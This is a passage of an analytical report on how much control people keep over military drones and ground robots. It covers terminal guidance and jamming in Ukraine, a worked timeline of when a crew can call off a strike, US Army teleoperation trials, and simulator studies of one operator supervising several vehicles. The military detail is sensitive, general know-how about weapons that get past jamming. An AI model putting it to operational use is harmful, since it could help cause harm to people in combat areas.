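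| Assisted navigation | Software, at least in part | Operator | Pilot, unless the drone also has terminal guidance | The drone flies on or turns back, depending on the system |

A fibre-optic drone unwinds a cable, thinner than fishing line, that carries the pilot's commands and the video. The picture is clearer than over radio, with almost no delay, and the drone can fly behind a hill or into a building without losing contact. The pilot does the same job as before, but it is harder in some ways because the drone cannot safely circle or double back over its own cable. Several operators told Jajcay that they resisted using fibre-optic drones. An Azov drone officer interviewed in Channel 24's *Не на оптоволокні* in May 2026 said that these drones fly lower and slower than radio-controlled ones and that the cable can snap.

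Even so, the use of fiber-optic drones has grown quickly. Russia first used them on a large scale in its Kursk region in August 2024, and Ukraine caught up in 2025 and approved more than 80 designs of its own within months, according to Atlantic Council's *Fiber-optic drones have emerged as critical kit for both Russia and Ukraine*. Vivdych's *20% to 70%* (2026) reports that by September 2026 they made up 70 per cent of the drones that Ukraine's National Guard used, up from about a fifth. The Azov officer thought that the Russians facing him still used radio more often, mainly for its longer range. But in November 2026 NV's *Russia deploys fiber-optic Molniya drones flying at 50 meters, immune to jamming* reported that Russia was expanding its use of another cable-controlled model. The National Guard, at least, has dealt with jamming mainly by improving the human pilot's connection to the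 drone.

Terminal guidance, which Ukrainians also call last-mile navigation, automates only the end of the flight. The pilot flies to the area by hand, finds a target in the video and locks the software onto it. In a demonstration for CSIS by the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law, the pilot flipped one switch, a red square appeared around a moving truck, and the software began to steer. With VGI-9, a widely used system, the pilot can still nudge the drone towards a particular part of the vehicle while the radio works. Without that help, the software can usually reach a tank but can't reliably hit its weakest point, a limitation OSW also mentions.

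Assisted navigation automates the earlier part of the flight. VGI-9 includes a simple form, a cruise control that holds height, speed and direction through a jammed area until the pilot can take over again. IEEE Spectrum's *How Ukraine’s Killer Drones Are Beating Russian Jamming* describes a more capable drone that uses landmarks such as crossroads to correct its position, then either returns home or carries on until it regains a satellite position. Pasika, a Ukrainian system that can also manage groups of drones, flies an FPV drone to a chosen area and keeps it circling there until the operator orders a strike.

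### One attack, second by second

A New York Times report, copied in the AI Incident Database, describes an attack near the Russian border by a pilot called Lipa and his navigator, Bober. According to its opening, which *Ukranian Drones* reposts, a surveillance drone had detected signs of a Russian drone team in abandoned warehouses. Another pilot had already tried to attack twice with standard drones, but jamming had stopped both attempts.

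Lipa flew a Bumblebee, a drone with terminal guidance. He pointed its camera at one side of a building from high above the village. Bober compared the picture with a digital map and agreed that they had found the target. Lipa locked on and flipped a switch, and the drone dived without further input from him. It lost its signal on the way down.

A simplified example shows how long a crew has to call off an attack. Suppose a drone flies at a steady 20 metres a second towards a parked truck two kilometres away, and the truck carries a jammer with a range of 300 metres. With terminal guidance, the pilot locks on to the truck from 500 metres away.

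| Time | Distance left | Ordinary radio | Fibre-optic cable | Terminal guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 2,000 m | Pilot can turn away | Pilot can turn away | Pilot can turn away |
| 75 s | 500 m | Pilot can turn away | Pilot can turn away | Software takes over; pilot can intervene if the system allows it |
| 85 s | 300 m | Connection fails; nobody is steering | Pilot can turn away | Connection fails; software keeps steering |
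| 99 s | 20 m | Drone has probably crashed or missed | Too late for the pilot to react | Nobody can stop it |

A pilot who controls the drone through a cable can call off the attack until about the last second. With terminal guidance, the pilot has at most ten seconds after lock-on to call it off, and nobody can intervene in the fifteen seconds after that. Whether the pilot has those ten seconds depends on the product. CSIS reports that in practice Ukrainian operators can override autonomous functions, but for VGI-9 it mentions only small corrections after lock-on, not a way to cancel the attack.

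### Lost link and the authority to stop

The Reaper at Nogales was programmed to climb and fly a set route if it lost its link. What an FPV drone does after losing its link depends on the control method its crew chooses. Jamming usually ends the attack if the drone is flown by ordinary radio, but a drone with terminal guidance can continue its attack after the crew has lost the ability to stop it.

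If soldiers climb out of the truck with their hands up twelve seconds after lock-on, the pilot still has the authority to call off the strike but no means of doing so. In effect, the pilot made the final decision at 500 metres, using whatever the video showed at that distance. On the ten-level scale, people still choose the target. The choice to continue resembles management by exception for ten seconds, after which the machine carries on and the pilot can no longer veto it.

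A drone that guides itself towards a truck follows whatever its software identifies as the truck. If the software switches to a car alongside, the pilot may have no connection through which to notice or correct the mistake. A mortar crew cannot recall a shell either, and few people would call a shell autonomous, but it falls roughly where the crew aimed it.

RBC-Ukraine's *Дрон сам находит и уничтожает цель* reports that troops will decide on each mission whether to use automatic guidance. The crew therefore has authority over the control mode and decides whether to give up the ability to call off an attack late. If a commander insists on attacking through heavy jamming, however, the crew may have little real choice unless they have a cable drone available.

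### How much guidance helps

Terminal guidance was rare until recently. According to Breaking Defense (2025), about 10,000 of the nearly two million drones Ukraine contracted for in 2024, or about 0.5 per cent, were AI-guided. Kateryna Bondar, who wrote the CSIS study, estimated that the military wanted to raise the share to at least half in 2025. In June 2025, the Institute for the Study of War's *The battlefield AI revolution is not here yet* found that such drones still needed an operator to identify targets and generally needed some communication. OSW judged in October that the technology needed more work before wide deployment, partly because poor video made targets hard to track.

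Ukraine's Ministry of Defence gives a more optimistic account. Its *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones* announced in September 2026 that successful strikes using AI guidance had increased tenfold since the start of the year. It gave neither the starting number nor the total number of attempts, so the increase is evidence of growing use but not of a better hit rate. Ukrainian forces were using more than 70 AI and computer-vision systems to strike targets. Brave1, the government's defence technology cluster, offered 46 AI products through its marketplace, according to LB.ua's *У Brave1 розповіли як тестують донаведення дронів на рухомі наземні цілі* (2026).

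In the best-known claim about effectiveness, CSIS reports that autonomous navigation raises the success rate from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. Several people in the military and in drone companies agreed on these figures, but CSIS did not measure them, and some of those companies sell the systems.

On a rough calculation from Jajcay's count, his team's hit rate would have risen from 43 to 74 per cent if guidance had rescued every sortie lost to enemy jamming. That is within the range CSIS reports, but the rate would have less than doubled, whereas the study claims a three- or fourfold improvement. That claim depends heavily on a low starting hit rate. Even 74 per cent may be too high, because some drones probably lost contact before the pilot could have locked onto a target, and some warheads would have failed to explode. But guidance might also have saved some attacks that failed through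 pilot error.

The ministry's September test is better evidence that the software can hit a moving target. Seven companies each sent drones two kilometres to attack a lightly armoured vehicle. The drone had to acquire the vehicle from at least 500 metres away and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls. Six passed by hitting it at least twice in three attempts.

That is a lenient standard, since a system that hits half the time would have an even chance of passing. Six passes out of seven is roughly what we would expect if each system hit three times in four, but with so few attempts the true rate could be noticeably higher or lower. The ministry did not mention jamming in the test or compare the drones with human pilots on the same course. A trial that included jamming and human pilots would do more to settle the argument than more interviews.

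Guidance has a clearer advantage in training. A Ukrainian instructor told CSIS that operators could learn the autonomous functions in hours or even minutes. These functions mainly reduce the skill needed for the final approach, so pilots still need the two-month FPV course to fly the drone by hand to within sight of the target.

### Who decides to strike

The ministry says a human still makes the decision to strike. Terminal guidance is consistent with this if the decision means locking onto a target, but not if the human must be able to stop the drone until impact. According to UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?*, the ministry's rules prohibit fully autonomous operation and require a human to verify targets in the final stages of interception. If a drone loses its connection 300 metres from the target, the human has to verify the target before then.

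The September test leaves some doubt about even the earlier decision, because LB.ua reported that the drone had to acquire the moving vehicle by itself. Whether the pilot or the software picks out the target matters little in practice on a test range with one vehicle, but on a road that soldiers and civilians share, picking out the target means choosing whom to attack.

Andrew Hoskins, a professor at the University of Edinburgh, told UNITED24 Media that the human in the loop is an illusion because operators come under pressure to defer to the machine's speed and authority. His objection applies best to software that proposes targets. Lipa and Bober found their own target and checked it against a map rather than approving a machine's suggestion. Their control was weakest later, when they could no longer act on new information.

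At least one reported attack was much more automated. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone engineer, told New Scientist that ten quadcopters had flown towards Russian positions near Bakhmut two years earlier, programmed to attack whatever they found, with no video or connection back to an operator. Operators later flew other drones over the area and found that the attack had hit a couple of soldiers and a truck. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) describes it as a one-off test. The account rests on Kokhanovskyy's word. If it is accurate, the drones' software selected the targets after people had chosen the area and launch time.

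OSW expects the pressure of the war to lead Ukraine to hand strike decisions to drones eventually. Bohdan Dolintse, a Ukrainian weapons expert interviewed in Uriadovyi Kurier's *Системи мають бути простими, зрозумілими та стійкими*, expects pilots to become mission managers who set the task and its limits. He also thinks current AI models are mostly worse than people at telling friend from enemy when both are camouflaged. CSIS is more positive about software's ability to see through camouflage and decoys, but also reports that they can confuse target recognition. One developer interviewed in the BBC's *The new AI arms race changing the war in Ukraine* has left automatic firing out of his system for fear of hitting friendly troops. He said he could enable it, but wants more feedback from ground forces on when it would be safe.

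## Ground robots in US Army trials and in Ukraine

The driver of a ground robot must avoid obstacles for the whole journey, while an FPV pilot flies through mostly empty air until the last seconds of an attack. The robot's camera is mounted low, so tall grass can block the driver's view, and a ditch or tree stump on the route can end the mission.

A single fixed camera also gives the driver a narrow, flat picture. The driver cannot look sideways before a turn and may mistake a shadow across the track for a hole. Signal delay makes this worse. At 16 km/h, a half-second delay means the robot is about two metres past the spot shown on the screen. Because the driver is watching the screen, somebody else has to watch for danger nearby.

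Better displays solve part of the problem. *An Overview of Humans and Autonomy for Military Environments* (Barnes, Chen and colleagues, 2013) reviews several years of US Army research. In one study, nine people drove a Talon, a small bomb-disposal robot, and worked its arm. They were faster and reported less effort with a stereo picture than with an ordinary one. In another, soldiers searched an area through a stereo camera that they aimed by moving their heads. It gave no measurable advantage on an easy search, but on a harder one, with three-dimensional sound added, soldiers found targets faster than with a joystick and helmet display. The equipment was too bulky for infantry.

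### Three ways to drive one course

From 2004 to 2008 the US Army ran a research programme on how soldiers should control ground robots. Alban, Cosenzo and colleagues describe its final trial, at Fort Bliss, Texas, in *Robotics Collaboration Army Technology Objective Capstone Soldier Experiment*. Thirteen soldiers took turns at a workstation inside a moving armoured vehicle, driving a four-wheeled robot along 3.3 kilometres of desert road at no more than 16 km/h. Each soldier drove the course six times, twice in each of three control modes.

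With teleoperation, the soldier steered by joystick throughout. In the other two modes, the robot followed a planned route by itself and the soldier intervened at obstacles. In one, the soldier had to stop the robot and switch to teleoperation. In the other, the soldier moved a "steerable waypoint" 20 to 60 metres ahead of the robot left or right while the software chose the path towards it. The course included barrels, which the robot's laser sensor could detect, and traffic cones, which were too low for it to detect.

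| Average result | Teleoperation | Automatic driving with teleoperation at obstacles | Automatic driving with a steerable waypoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for the course | 16 min 44 s | 23 min 46 s | 24 min 31 s |
| Time per obstacle | 19.6 s | 26.4 s | 30.8 s |
| Time standing still at each obstacle | 0.02 s | 2.8 s | 0.7 s |
| Distance from the ideal route at obstacles | 1.2 m | 1.2 m | 2.3 m |
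| Share of time the soldier was steering | 100% | 53% | 56% |

Alban and colleagues credit the automation with cutting the driving task by 45 per cent, but runs with it took over 40 per cent longer than runs with teleoperation alone. If the shares in the table apply to the whole course, a soldier steered for almost 17 minutes with teleoperation alone and for about 12 and a half minutes, a quarter less, with automatic driving and teleoperation at obstacles.

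The soldiers also did not use the spare time to become better informed. During each run, the researchers asked them roughly 12 questions over headphones, such as how long the robot would take to reach the next checkpoint. Soldiers answered 79 per cent of these forward-looking questions correctly when teleoperating and 68 or 69 per cent with automatic driving, although the difference could be due to chance.

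The soldiers rated teleoperation nine out of ten, automatic driving seven and the steerable waypoint four. They complained of "fighting the bot", as the robot took its own path to the waypoint and kept stopping. Only four of the thirteen soldiers would have used the steerable waypoint on a mission.

Several features of the trial favoured teleoperation. The soldiers were all tank crewmen trained to keep direct control of their vehicle, and they had only half a day to learn the new system. The cones ensured that the software would need help. The "ideal" route was one that an expert had driven by hand.

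Even so, all thirteen soldiers said they would use automatic driving in the field. They thought it would suit convoys and long distances because it would free them to look for roadside bombs, whereas teleoperation took all their attention. They preferred teleoperation when the robot had to stay hidden or when there was no time to plan a route. The trial therefore supports giving operators both modes and a quicker way to switch between them, which the soldiers requested because the robot had to stop each time they took over.

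### Detecting, deciding and placing waypoints

The Fort Bliss trial compared ways of steering, while other experiments tested who should notice a hazard and decide how to respond. Barnes and colleagues summarise one in which people operated small robots in a 1:35 scale model of an Iraqi city. The robot had to stop for anything significant in its path, identify it and choose a response under the rules of engagement.

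People who did everything by hand detected 37 per cent of the objects. Detection rose to 67 per cent when software detected the objects, identified them and chose the response, with the operator able to override the identification and the response. It was 58 per cent when the operator identified the objects and software did the rest. Software did the detecting in both conditions, so the division of work probably doesn't explain the nine-point gap between them. Both rates are well above the manual one, which matters for teleoperation because a person busy steering misses most of what appears unexpectedly.

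People were more useful at identifying the objects. The mixed arrangement led to better decisions than either manual control or full automation, except under heavy workload. But overrides sometimes made the outcome worse.

A second experiment looked at overrides more closely, in a computer simulation where pedestrians crossed the robot's path. The researchers compared full automation, management by consent (the robot always stopped and waited for approval) and management by exception (the robot went ahead unless overridden). The software was right 90 per cent of the time in some runs and 60 per cent in others.

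Management by exception gave the best results overall. Operators corrected many of the 60 per cent system's poor choices and mostly left the 90 per cent system alone. Under management by consent, they changed too many good suggestions, yet they trusted it more than full automation. The success of management by exception conflicts with the warning from Cummings and colleagues that it is dangerous in military command. But the robots in the experiment chose how to behave near pedestrians, not whether to fire, so the result is better evidence about driving than about weapons.

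The same review also covers a software assistant and speech control. The assistant, RoboLeader, proposed new routes for a group of simulated robots and carried them out once the operator agreed. Operators rerouted up to eight robots around unexpected obstacles faster with RoboLeader than by hand. Speech control worked well for separate commands, such as choosing from a menu or moving a robot's arm while driving with the other controls. It was worse than manual control for turning the robot or aiming its camera, because continuous movements are hard to direct with separate spoken commands.

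In *Integrating Human-Robot Teaming Dynamics into Mission Planning Tools for Transparent Tactics*, Aldridge, Errico and colleagues describe an experiment at the US Military Academy at West Point on how many waypoints an operator should have to place. Each of 22 participants moved four simulated robots across a flat field in a wedge formation, pausing at three lines to radio for permission to continue. In one condition, they placed a waypoint for every robot at every line, 12 in all. In the other, they placed one waypoint per line, and the robots arranged themselves around it.

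When participants set waypoints for each robot separately, they averaged 9.5 points out of 12 for keeping formation. Eight had near-collisions and four had collisions. When they set one waypoint for the whole team, everyone scored 12 because the software always formed a perfect wedge. The score therefore measures how often people misplace waypoints, not how well robots would keep formation in a wood.

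Participants correctly answered 93 per cent of spoken questions testing their awareness of the situation with the team waypoint and 88 per cent with individual ones, a statistically significant difference. Mission time and reported mental effort were about the same. The two conditions also used different map programs. Participants placed the team waypoints before the robots set off but the individual ones during the mission, so planning ahead may explain part of the difference in awareness.

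### The Robotic Combat Vehicle

The US Army tried to use this research to build a fighting vehicle. The Congressional Research Service (2024) describes plans for light, medium and heavy versions of a Robotic Combat Vehicle, which would scout ahead of crewed vehicles and guard their flanks. Operators would ride in the crewed vehicles. The Army hoped better navigation software might eventually let one operator control several robots, which implies that each robot initially needed at least one operator.

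In a trial at Fort Carson, Colorado, in July and August 2020, soldiers used two modified Bradley fighting vehicles to control four robots built from M113 armoured personnel carriers (Roque, 2020). A Bradley can carry several operators, so two robots per control vehicle does not mean a fan-out of two.

The general in charge, Ross Coffman, told Janes that a map showing the robots' positions had "blown away" the Army. Target-recognition software worked only while the robot stood still, and the weapon mount was not steady enough on rough ground. Later that year, the Army tested four light robots in a month-long trial at Fort Benning, Georgia, according to the U.S. Army's *‘Game Changer’ for RCVs at Fort Benning*. It ran larger experiments in 2022 and 2023.

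The Army also studied which hand controller to issue. In *Warfighter Systems Integration of Robotic Combat Vehicle Controllers* (Cheng, 2025), 20 soldiers tried eight controllers in a laboratory crew station, driving an obstacle course and shooting at 20 stationary targets. With one controller, soldiers drove faster and had fewer collisions than with some of the others. They also hit the targets sooner with it than with the controller they said they preferred for shooting. Soldiers' ratings, like those from Fort Bliss, are therefore a poor substitute for measured performance, although the two agreed at Fort Bliss.

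In early 2025 Textron won the competition to build the light version with its Ripsaw 3, and the Army then cancelled the programme. An official quoted by Breaking Defense, in a passage copied on the blog washparkprophet (2025), said the Army still needed such robots but did not want to depend on one supplier at almost $3 million per vehicle. Defense Daily's *Collins Slams Army’s Decision To Cancel Robotic Combat Vehicle* reports that Senator Susan Collins called the decision "a real mistake". Defense Daily's *Army Pursuing New Unmanned Ground Commercial Robotic Vehicle Effort* reports that by August the Army was asking companies about using commercial vehicles as a cheaper option.

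The programme ended because of money and procurement, so its cancellation is not evidence that soldiers could not control the robots. But it left the US Army without large-scale experience of using them. Ukraine has that experience, using robots that cost $10,000 to $30,000 each, according to Washington Technology's *A Ukrainian ground robot defended a position from Russian assault* (2026). One Robotic Combat Vehicle would have cost as much as at least a hundred of them.

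### Thirty thousand missions a month

Ukraine's use of ground robots grew roughly tenfold in a year. Deccan Herald's *Killer robots* gives the figures below for November and March, and Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (2026) gives those for January and October. All the figures originally came from the defence ministry.

| Month | Ground robot missions |
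|---|---|
| November 2025 | 2,900 |
| January 2026 | 7,511 |
| March 2026 | more than 9,000 |
| October 2026 | 31,398 |

The March figure almost certainly covers missions of all kinds, although Deccan Herald says the robots carried explosives or other weapons. President Zelensky gave a total of more than 22,000 missions of all kinds for about the same three months, and the monthly figures fit that total. Most missions are supply runs on roads where Russian drones have made ordinary trucks too vulnerable. Others evacuate wounded soldiers, lay or clear mines, or attack. Units log each successful mission to earn points towards new equipment, so the counts leave out robots that failed to arrive.

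### A machine gun at a crossroads

In the summer of 2025 a Ukrainian crew used one armed robot to hold a road junction for 45 days. The robot, a Droid TW 12.7, is a tracked vehicle with a heavy machine gun. Its crew came from the 3rd Assault Brigade's robot platoon, which grew into the strike unit NC13 that September.

Washington Technology reports that the operator was about ten kilometres from the junction. Aerial drones watched the approaches, and after someone had confirmed a threat, the operator received a signal and fired. Glavred's *Замість взводу* adds that the robot moved between positions at the request of a command and observation post. The operator therefore relied on other people to find targets and decide where to position the gun. The manufacturer advertises radio control at up to 24 kilometres, so the link was probably radio.

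The robot was at the junction for only part of the 45 days. According to Defence Leaders' *Ukrainian Combat Robot Holds Frontline Position for Six Weeks*, it drove forward each day and withdrew to cover each evening. Glavred describes a two-day cycle in which a crew four kilometres behind the front serviced it for about four hours, or two hours once it had better batteries. Both accounts may be true if the evening shelter was close to the junction.

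ArmyInform's *Our terminator* (2025) reports no Ukrainian casualties. According to LBC's *Ukraine deploys robotic machine gunner that held back Russian troops for weeks*, NC13 commander Mykola Zinkevych (call sign Makar) said the Russians never hit the robot or realised what it was. Khomenko's *Ukraine’s Gun-Wielding Robot Holds Frontline Solo for Over a Month* mentions several failed attempts to destroy it, though the Russians could have fired at the position without knowing that it held a robot. LBC also reports that the Russians attacked in bad weather that hid them from ordinary drones, which is hard to reconcile with constant surveillance from the air.

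Nearly all these details come from Zinkevych, his corps or the manufacturer. Even if they are accurate, the case is unusual. Most ground robots last about 24 hours before their batteries run out or the enemy destroys them, according to Deccan Herald. Oleksandr Yabchanka, who is in charge of ground robots in another Ukrainian unit, the Da Vinci Wolves, told Channel 24 in August 2026 that he had once expected gun turrets to replace infantrymen but had so far been wrong.

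### Attacks without infantry

In December 2024, Ukraine's Khartiia Brigade announced an assault without infantry near Lyptsi, north of Kharkiv, using dozens of unmanned ground and air vehicles (Kyiv Independent, *For first time, Ukraine attacks Russian positions using solely ground, FPV drones*). Military analyst Ryan (2026) notes that people still operated the vehicles.

The best-known attack came the next summer in the Kharkiv region, again under Zinkevych. Several small robots, each carrying 30 kilograms of explosives, drove towards a Russian position. An aerial drone dropped a bomb to clear the way, one robot drove in and exploded, and the others waited nearby. Two Russian soldiers held up a cardboard sign offering to surrender and walked to the Ukrainian lines. Zinkevych told LB.ua that his infantry occupied the position 15 minutes later without firing.

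Kottasová, Tarasova-Markina and Butenko report in *‘Robots don’t bleed’* that the pilot was miles behind the front, but neither they nor Zinkevych specify the control link or the size of the team. The only known loss was one robot. Zinkevych believes this was the first time that machines took prisoners without infantry, but Kottasová and colleagues consider the claim hard to corroborate. Soldiers still had to hold the position after the robots captured it.

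NC13 has since made such attacks routine. Its operators steer the robots with PlayStation 5 controllers because designing a special controller would have been slow and expensive, according to Verkkouutiset's *Robotti piti kiinni etulinjan asemista yli 40 päivää*. The unit has written its own control software, so an operator can move between robots from different manufacturers without learning a new system. New members take a 28-day course that also covers tactics, map reading and first aid.

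In a typical operation, two robots attack the target as a distraction while four more approach from behind and a reconnaissance drone films from above, according to Glavcom's *Армія роботів*. The unit also fits some explosive robots with two disposable grenade launchers. These robots fire both launchers, which can make the defenders think infantry are attacking, and then drive into the position and explode. Heavy drones drop smaller robots behind Russian lines.

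The results are harder to assess. Zinkevych told RBC-Ukraine in September 2026 that NC13 had carried out more than 419 successful missions in nine months and that 85 per cent of its planned strikes had succeeded. *How "Makar" is building the NC13 ground strike drone unit* (Tucha, 2026) lists more than 60 assault and special operations, 103 sabotage missions and over 400 strikes for the same period. The 419 missions were therefore probably individual strikes, since one operation can include several.

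The unit also advertises that it has saved 6,000 lives. Zinkevych explained to Tucha that this is the number of soldiers the same tasks would have required, for example eight to destroy a dugout that two robots can destroy. Most of those soldiers would have survived, so the figure is an estimate of how many soldiers the robots replaced. It also leaves out the people who support each robot. NC13 has its own workshop of engineers, mechanics, welders and programmers, and Zinkevych told LB.ua that even a small robot unit needs a team of specialists. He thinks other units give up on robots because they train drivers but neglect reconnaissance, planning and repair.

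Ground robots also fight alongside armed drones. *Armed robots are now battling on Ukraine's front line* (Noone, 2026) describes operators using three aerial drones and two robots with heavy machine guns to kill five Russian soldiers who had slipped behind Ukrainian lines near Dobropillya.

### Twenty-eight robots near Lyman

At the end of October 2026, Ukraine apparently sent 28 ground robots at once against Russian positions near Lyman. According to Russian accounts collected in Defence24's *28 robots for an assault?* (2026), 18 carried pairs of grenade launchers, two had automatic grenade launchers and eight carried explosive charges. Russian reconnaissance detected them, and drones stopped the attack with bombs and direct hits.

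*Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers* (Axe, 2026) treats the attack as a Ukrainian defeat. Defence24 is more cautious because the Ukrainian command had not confirmed the number of robots or the outcome. Pro-Russian sources reported that all 28 robots were destroyed, but the Russian video does not show whether any got close enough to fire. Ukraine appears to have lost no soldiers. At typical prices, losing every robot would have cost about $300,000 to $800,000.

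Nobody has published how many operators took part or which links they used. If each robot had its own driver, as in ordinary teleoperation, the attack needed 28 drivers plus the drone crews, all trying not to interfere with one another's signals. According to the available accounts, the attack failed because it was detected early, not because the operators were confused. Drones can easily find a group of slow vehicles crossing open ground, however well people steer them.

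### Why people still do the driving

An autopilot can usually fly a straight line between two waypoints, but on the ground that line may run through a pond or a minefield. At Fort Bliss, the robot's software missed low cones and did not recognise water as an obstacle. It also avoided things that soldiers would have driven over to stay hidden. Sensors have improved since 2008, but even a robot that detects every obstacle must still account for which routes the enemy can see.

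Ukrainian soldiers seem to disagree about how hard it is to drive a ground robot. Officials told Washington Technology that ground operations are much harder than flying because there are many more obstacles, and that a drone pilot cannot simply sit down and do the job. In a UNITED24 Media feature that Verkkouutiset summarises, Zinkevych says that anyone who has played video games can drive a robot at once, and that the hard part is planning, preparing and carrying out the mission. Both views could be right if most of the skill is in choosing the route and timing. In that case, software that only keeps the robot on a track would take over the easiest part of the operator's work.

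Laser scanners and powerful computers are also too expensive for a cheap vehicle that will probably last a day or is meant to explode. Designers of aircraft needed an autopilot from the start because an aircraft has to keep flying. A ground robot can stop when its driver is unsure or the link fails, so its designers could put off adding one, although a robot that stops near the front becomes an easy target.

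Unreliable control links are the strongest argument for more automation. Hills and vegetation block radio signals near the ground, and fibre-optic cable catches on trees and breaks. Ukraine is responding partly by improving the connections. 24h's *Ukraine tung 28 robot lao vào phòng tuyến Nga* (2026) reports efforts to fit each robot with several backup links. *Ukraine's army is turning Humvees into remote-controlled vehicles connected by Starlink* (Amir, 2026) describes larger vehicles that people drive by satellite.

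Software is taking over parts of the driving first. The Droid TW 12.7 can handle some rough terrain by itself, but accounts of the 45 days don't establish whether its crew used this feature. Channel 24 reports that robots dropped behind Russian lines travel to their targets autonomously. "Autonomously" may be too strong, because in his own account to RBC-Ukraine, Zinkevych praises individual operators for steering explosive robots to their targets. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has gone further in tests with four ground robots that detected, tracked and engaged simulated threats, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon tests pack hunting with autonomous war robots*.

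Ukrainian commanders want people to keep deciding whether to fire. Zinkevych told Kottasová and colleagues that he could imagine automating some processes but doubted that software could reliably tell friend from enemy. Olena Kryzhanivska, a defence analyst, gave Washington Technology another reason: children and elderly people still live where the robots fight.

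## Simulator experiments with one operator and several aircraft

A ground robot usually needs at least one driver, and a Predator needs a crew of two. Armed forces would like one operator to handle several vehicles. *GURU* (2026) cites a 2019 DARPA account that describes at least one operator per aircraft as normal military practice. US civil rules still require a waiver for one person to fly more than one small drone at a time. Researchers have therefore studied this arrangement mostly in simulators.

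### Neglect time and interaction time

Fan-out, the estimate of how many vehicles one operator can handle, depends on two durations. Neglect time is how long a vehicle performs acceptably without attention. Interaction time is how long the operator then needs to bring it back up to standard. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, give the usual formula, which researchers first developed for ground robots:

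fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

Suppose a drone can search alone for 60 seconds and then needs the operator for 20. After helping one drone, the operator has 60 seconds before that drone needs help again, which is enough to give three others 20 seconds each. The operator can therefore handle four drones, a fan-out of 60 ÷ 20 + 1 = 4.

This schedule works only if the drones need help one after another in perfect order. When two need it at once, one has to wait. Cummings and Mitchell add the waiting to the interaction time, because the vehicle performs below standard during both:

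fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

If each drone waits 20 seconds before every interaction, the fan-out falls to 60 ÷ 40 + 1 = 2.5, so the operator can properly handle only two drones.

A drone may have to wait while the operator helps another one. It also waits while the operator works out what is wrong and what to do, though the formula already counts this as interaction time. The longest waits can occur when the operator has not noticed that a drone needs help, and noticing may take seconds or minutes.

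Even with waiting included, Cummings and Mitchell treat the result as an upper bound. The formula assumes identical vehicles with separate tasks, and it leaves the operator no spare time. Several studies have found that performance drops markedly when people are busy more than 70 per cent of the time. In the example without waiting, each drone takes up a quarter of the operator's time, so a third drone would exceed that limit. Waiting times also grow with the fleet, because each extra drone lengthens the queue for the others. A waiting time measured with four drones is therefore a poor guide to what would happen with eight.

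### Problems that operators did not notice

Cummings and Mitchell measured these delays in an experiment with 12 people, nine of them serving officers or officer trainees. Each supervised four simulated aircraft attacking enemy air defences. The aircraft flew planned routes automatically, and the operator revised the plan when targets or threats changed. Each person completed two half-hour sessions, one with seven events that required replanning and one with 13.

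Each participant used one of four scheduling aids. The first was a table of text and the second a coloured timeline. The third also warned of busy periods and recommended schedule changes. The fourth used management by exception, so the software armed and fired the weapons at each target unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds.

Unnoticed problems caused the most waiting, an average of 264 seconds, compared with 82 seconds for decisions and 35 seconds in queues. The researchers counted a problem as unnoticed only if the operator was doing nothing else at the time. Some participants forgot to fire at a target and left the aircraft circling, while others let an aircraft fly into a danger zone.

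When Cummings and Mitchell included waiting in the formula, their capacity estimates for the busier session fell by 36 per cent with management by exception and by up to 67 per cent with the other aids. The aid that recommended changes did surprisingly badly because its users focused so much on smoothing out future busy periods that they neglected aircraft with current problems.

Management by exception did best on this measure, which covers delay but not whether the weapons hit the right targets. Only three people used each aid. Every session had four aircraft, so the falls in capacity were calculated with the formula, not observed by adding aircraft until operators failed.

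In *A Predictive Model for Human-Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, Crandall, Cummings and Nehme had 64 participants direct two, four, six and eight simulated vehicles to collect objects from an unmapped building. The building "blew up" after eight minutes, and the score was the number of objects collected minus the number of vehicles still inside.

Participants collected more objects with each increase in team size up to six vehicles, but not significantly more with eight. They also lost more vehicles as the team grew from two to six. When software suggested answers to an identification task and the vehicles chose their own destinations unless overruled within 15 seconds, participants collected significantly more objects but did not lose significantly fewer vehicles.

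How many vehicles a person can control therefore depends partly on what losses are acceptable. In this game, losing one vehicle cancelled out one object in the score, so six or eight vehicles gave the best score. A unit with expensive aircraft might reasonably limit each operator to two.

### From one drone to twelve missiles

Cummings and Guerlain (2007) found that an operator in a simulator could redirect up to 12 Tomahawk cruise missiles in flight, the highest number in the early research. The missiles steered and navigated by themselves, and the operator dealt only with the mission.

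*Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* compares that result with eight others, three of them from one experiment on small drones. Motion control was fully automatic in all of them, so the table shows only the two outer loops.

| What the operator handled | Automation of navigation | Automation of mission decisions | Most vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small drone, no aids | None | None | 1 |
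| Small drones with an autopilot | Consent | None | 2 |
| Small drones with audible alerts | None | Consent | 2 |
| Drones searching for targets | Consent or exception | Consent | 4 |
| Combat drones that propose plans | Consent | Consent | 4 |
| Combat drones attacking air defences | Consent | Short list of options, or consent | 5 |
| Munitions that search for their own targets | Fully automatic | Consent or exception | 8 |
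| Aircraft under air traffic control | Exception | Not applicable | 11 |
| Tomahawk missiles | Fully automatic | Consent | 12 |

The review concludes that operators can handle four or five vehicles when automation gives some help with navigation and needs their consent for mission decisions, and eight to 12 when either navigation or mission decisions are managed by exception. In the table, however, the Tomahawk operators handled the most vehicles while still approving mission decisions, so the larger numbers are more closely associated with automatic navigation than with giving up consent.

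The tasks also differed widely. A missile flies one way at high speed, which leaves little time or fuel for detailed instructions. The study of searching munitions assumed that they could find targets and divide the work among themselves, which real ones could not do at the time. In most of the studies, expert observers judged whether the operator was coping, so there was no common standard for "most vehicles".

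A later simulation described in the same review took fuel, missed targets and delays into account. The best number of combat drones was two to four, and performance deteriorated significantly beyond about five. This range is more useful to a commander than the largest number an operator managed to control, because it reflects both the benefit of adding an aircraft and the harm of neglecting the others.

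### Asking permission or waiting for a veto

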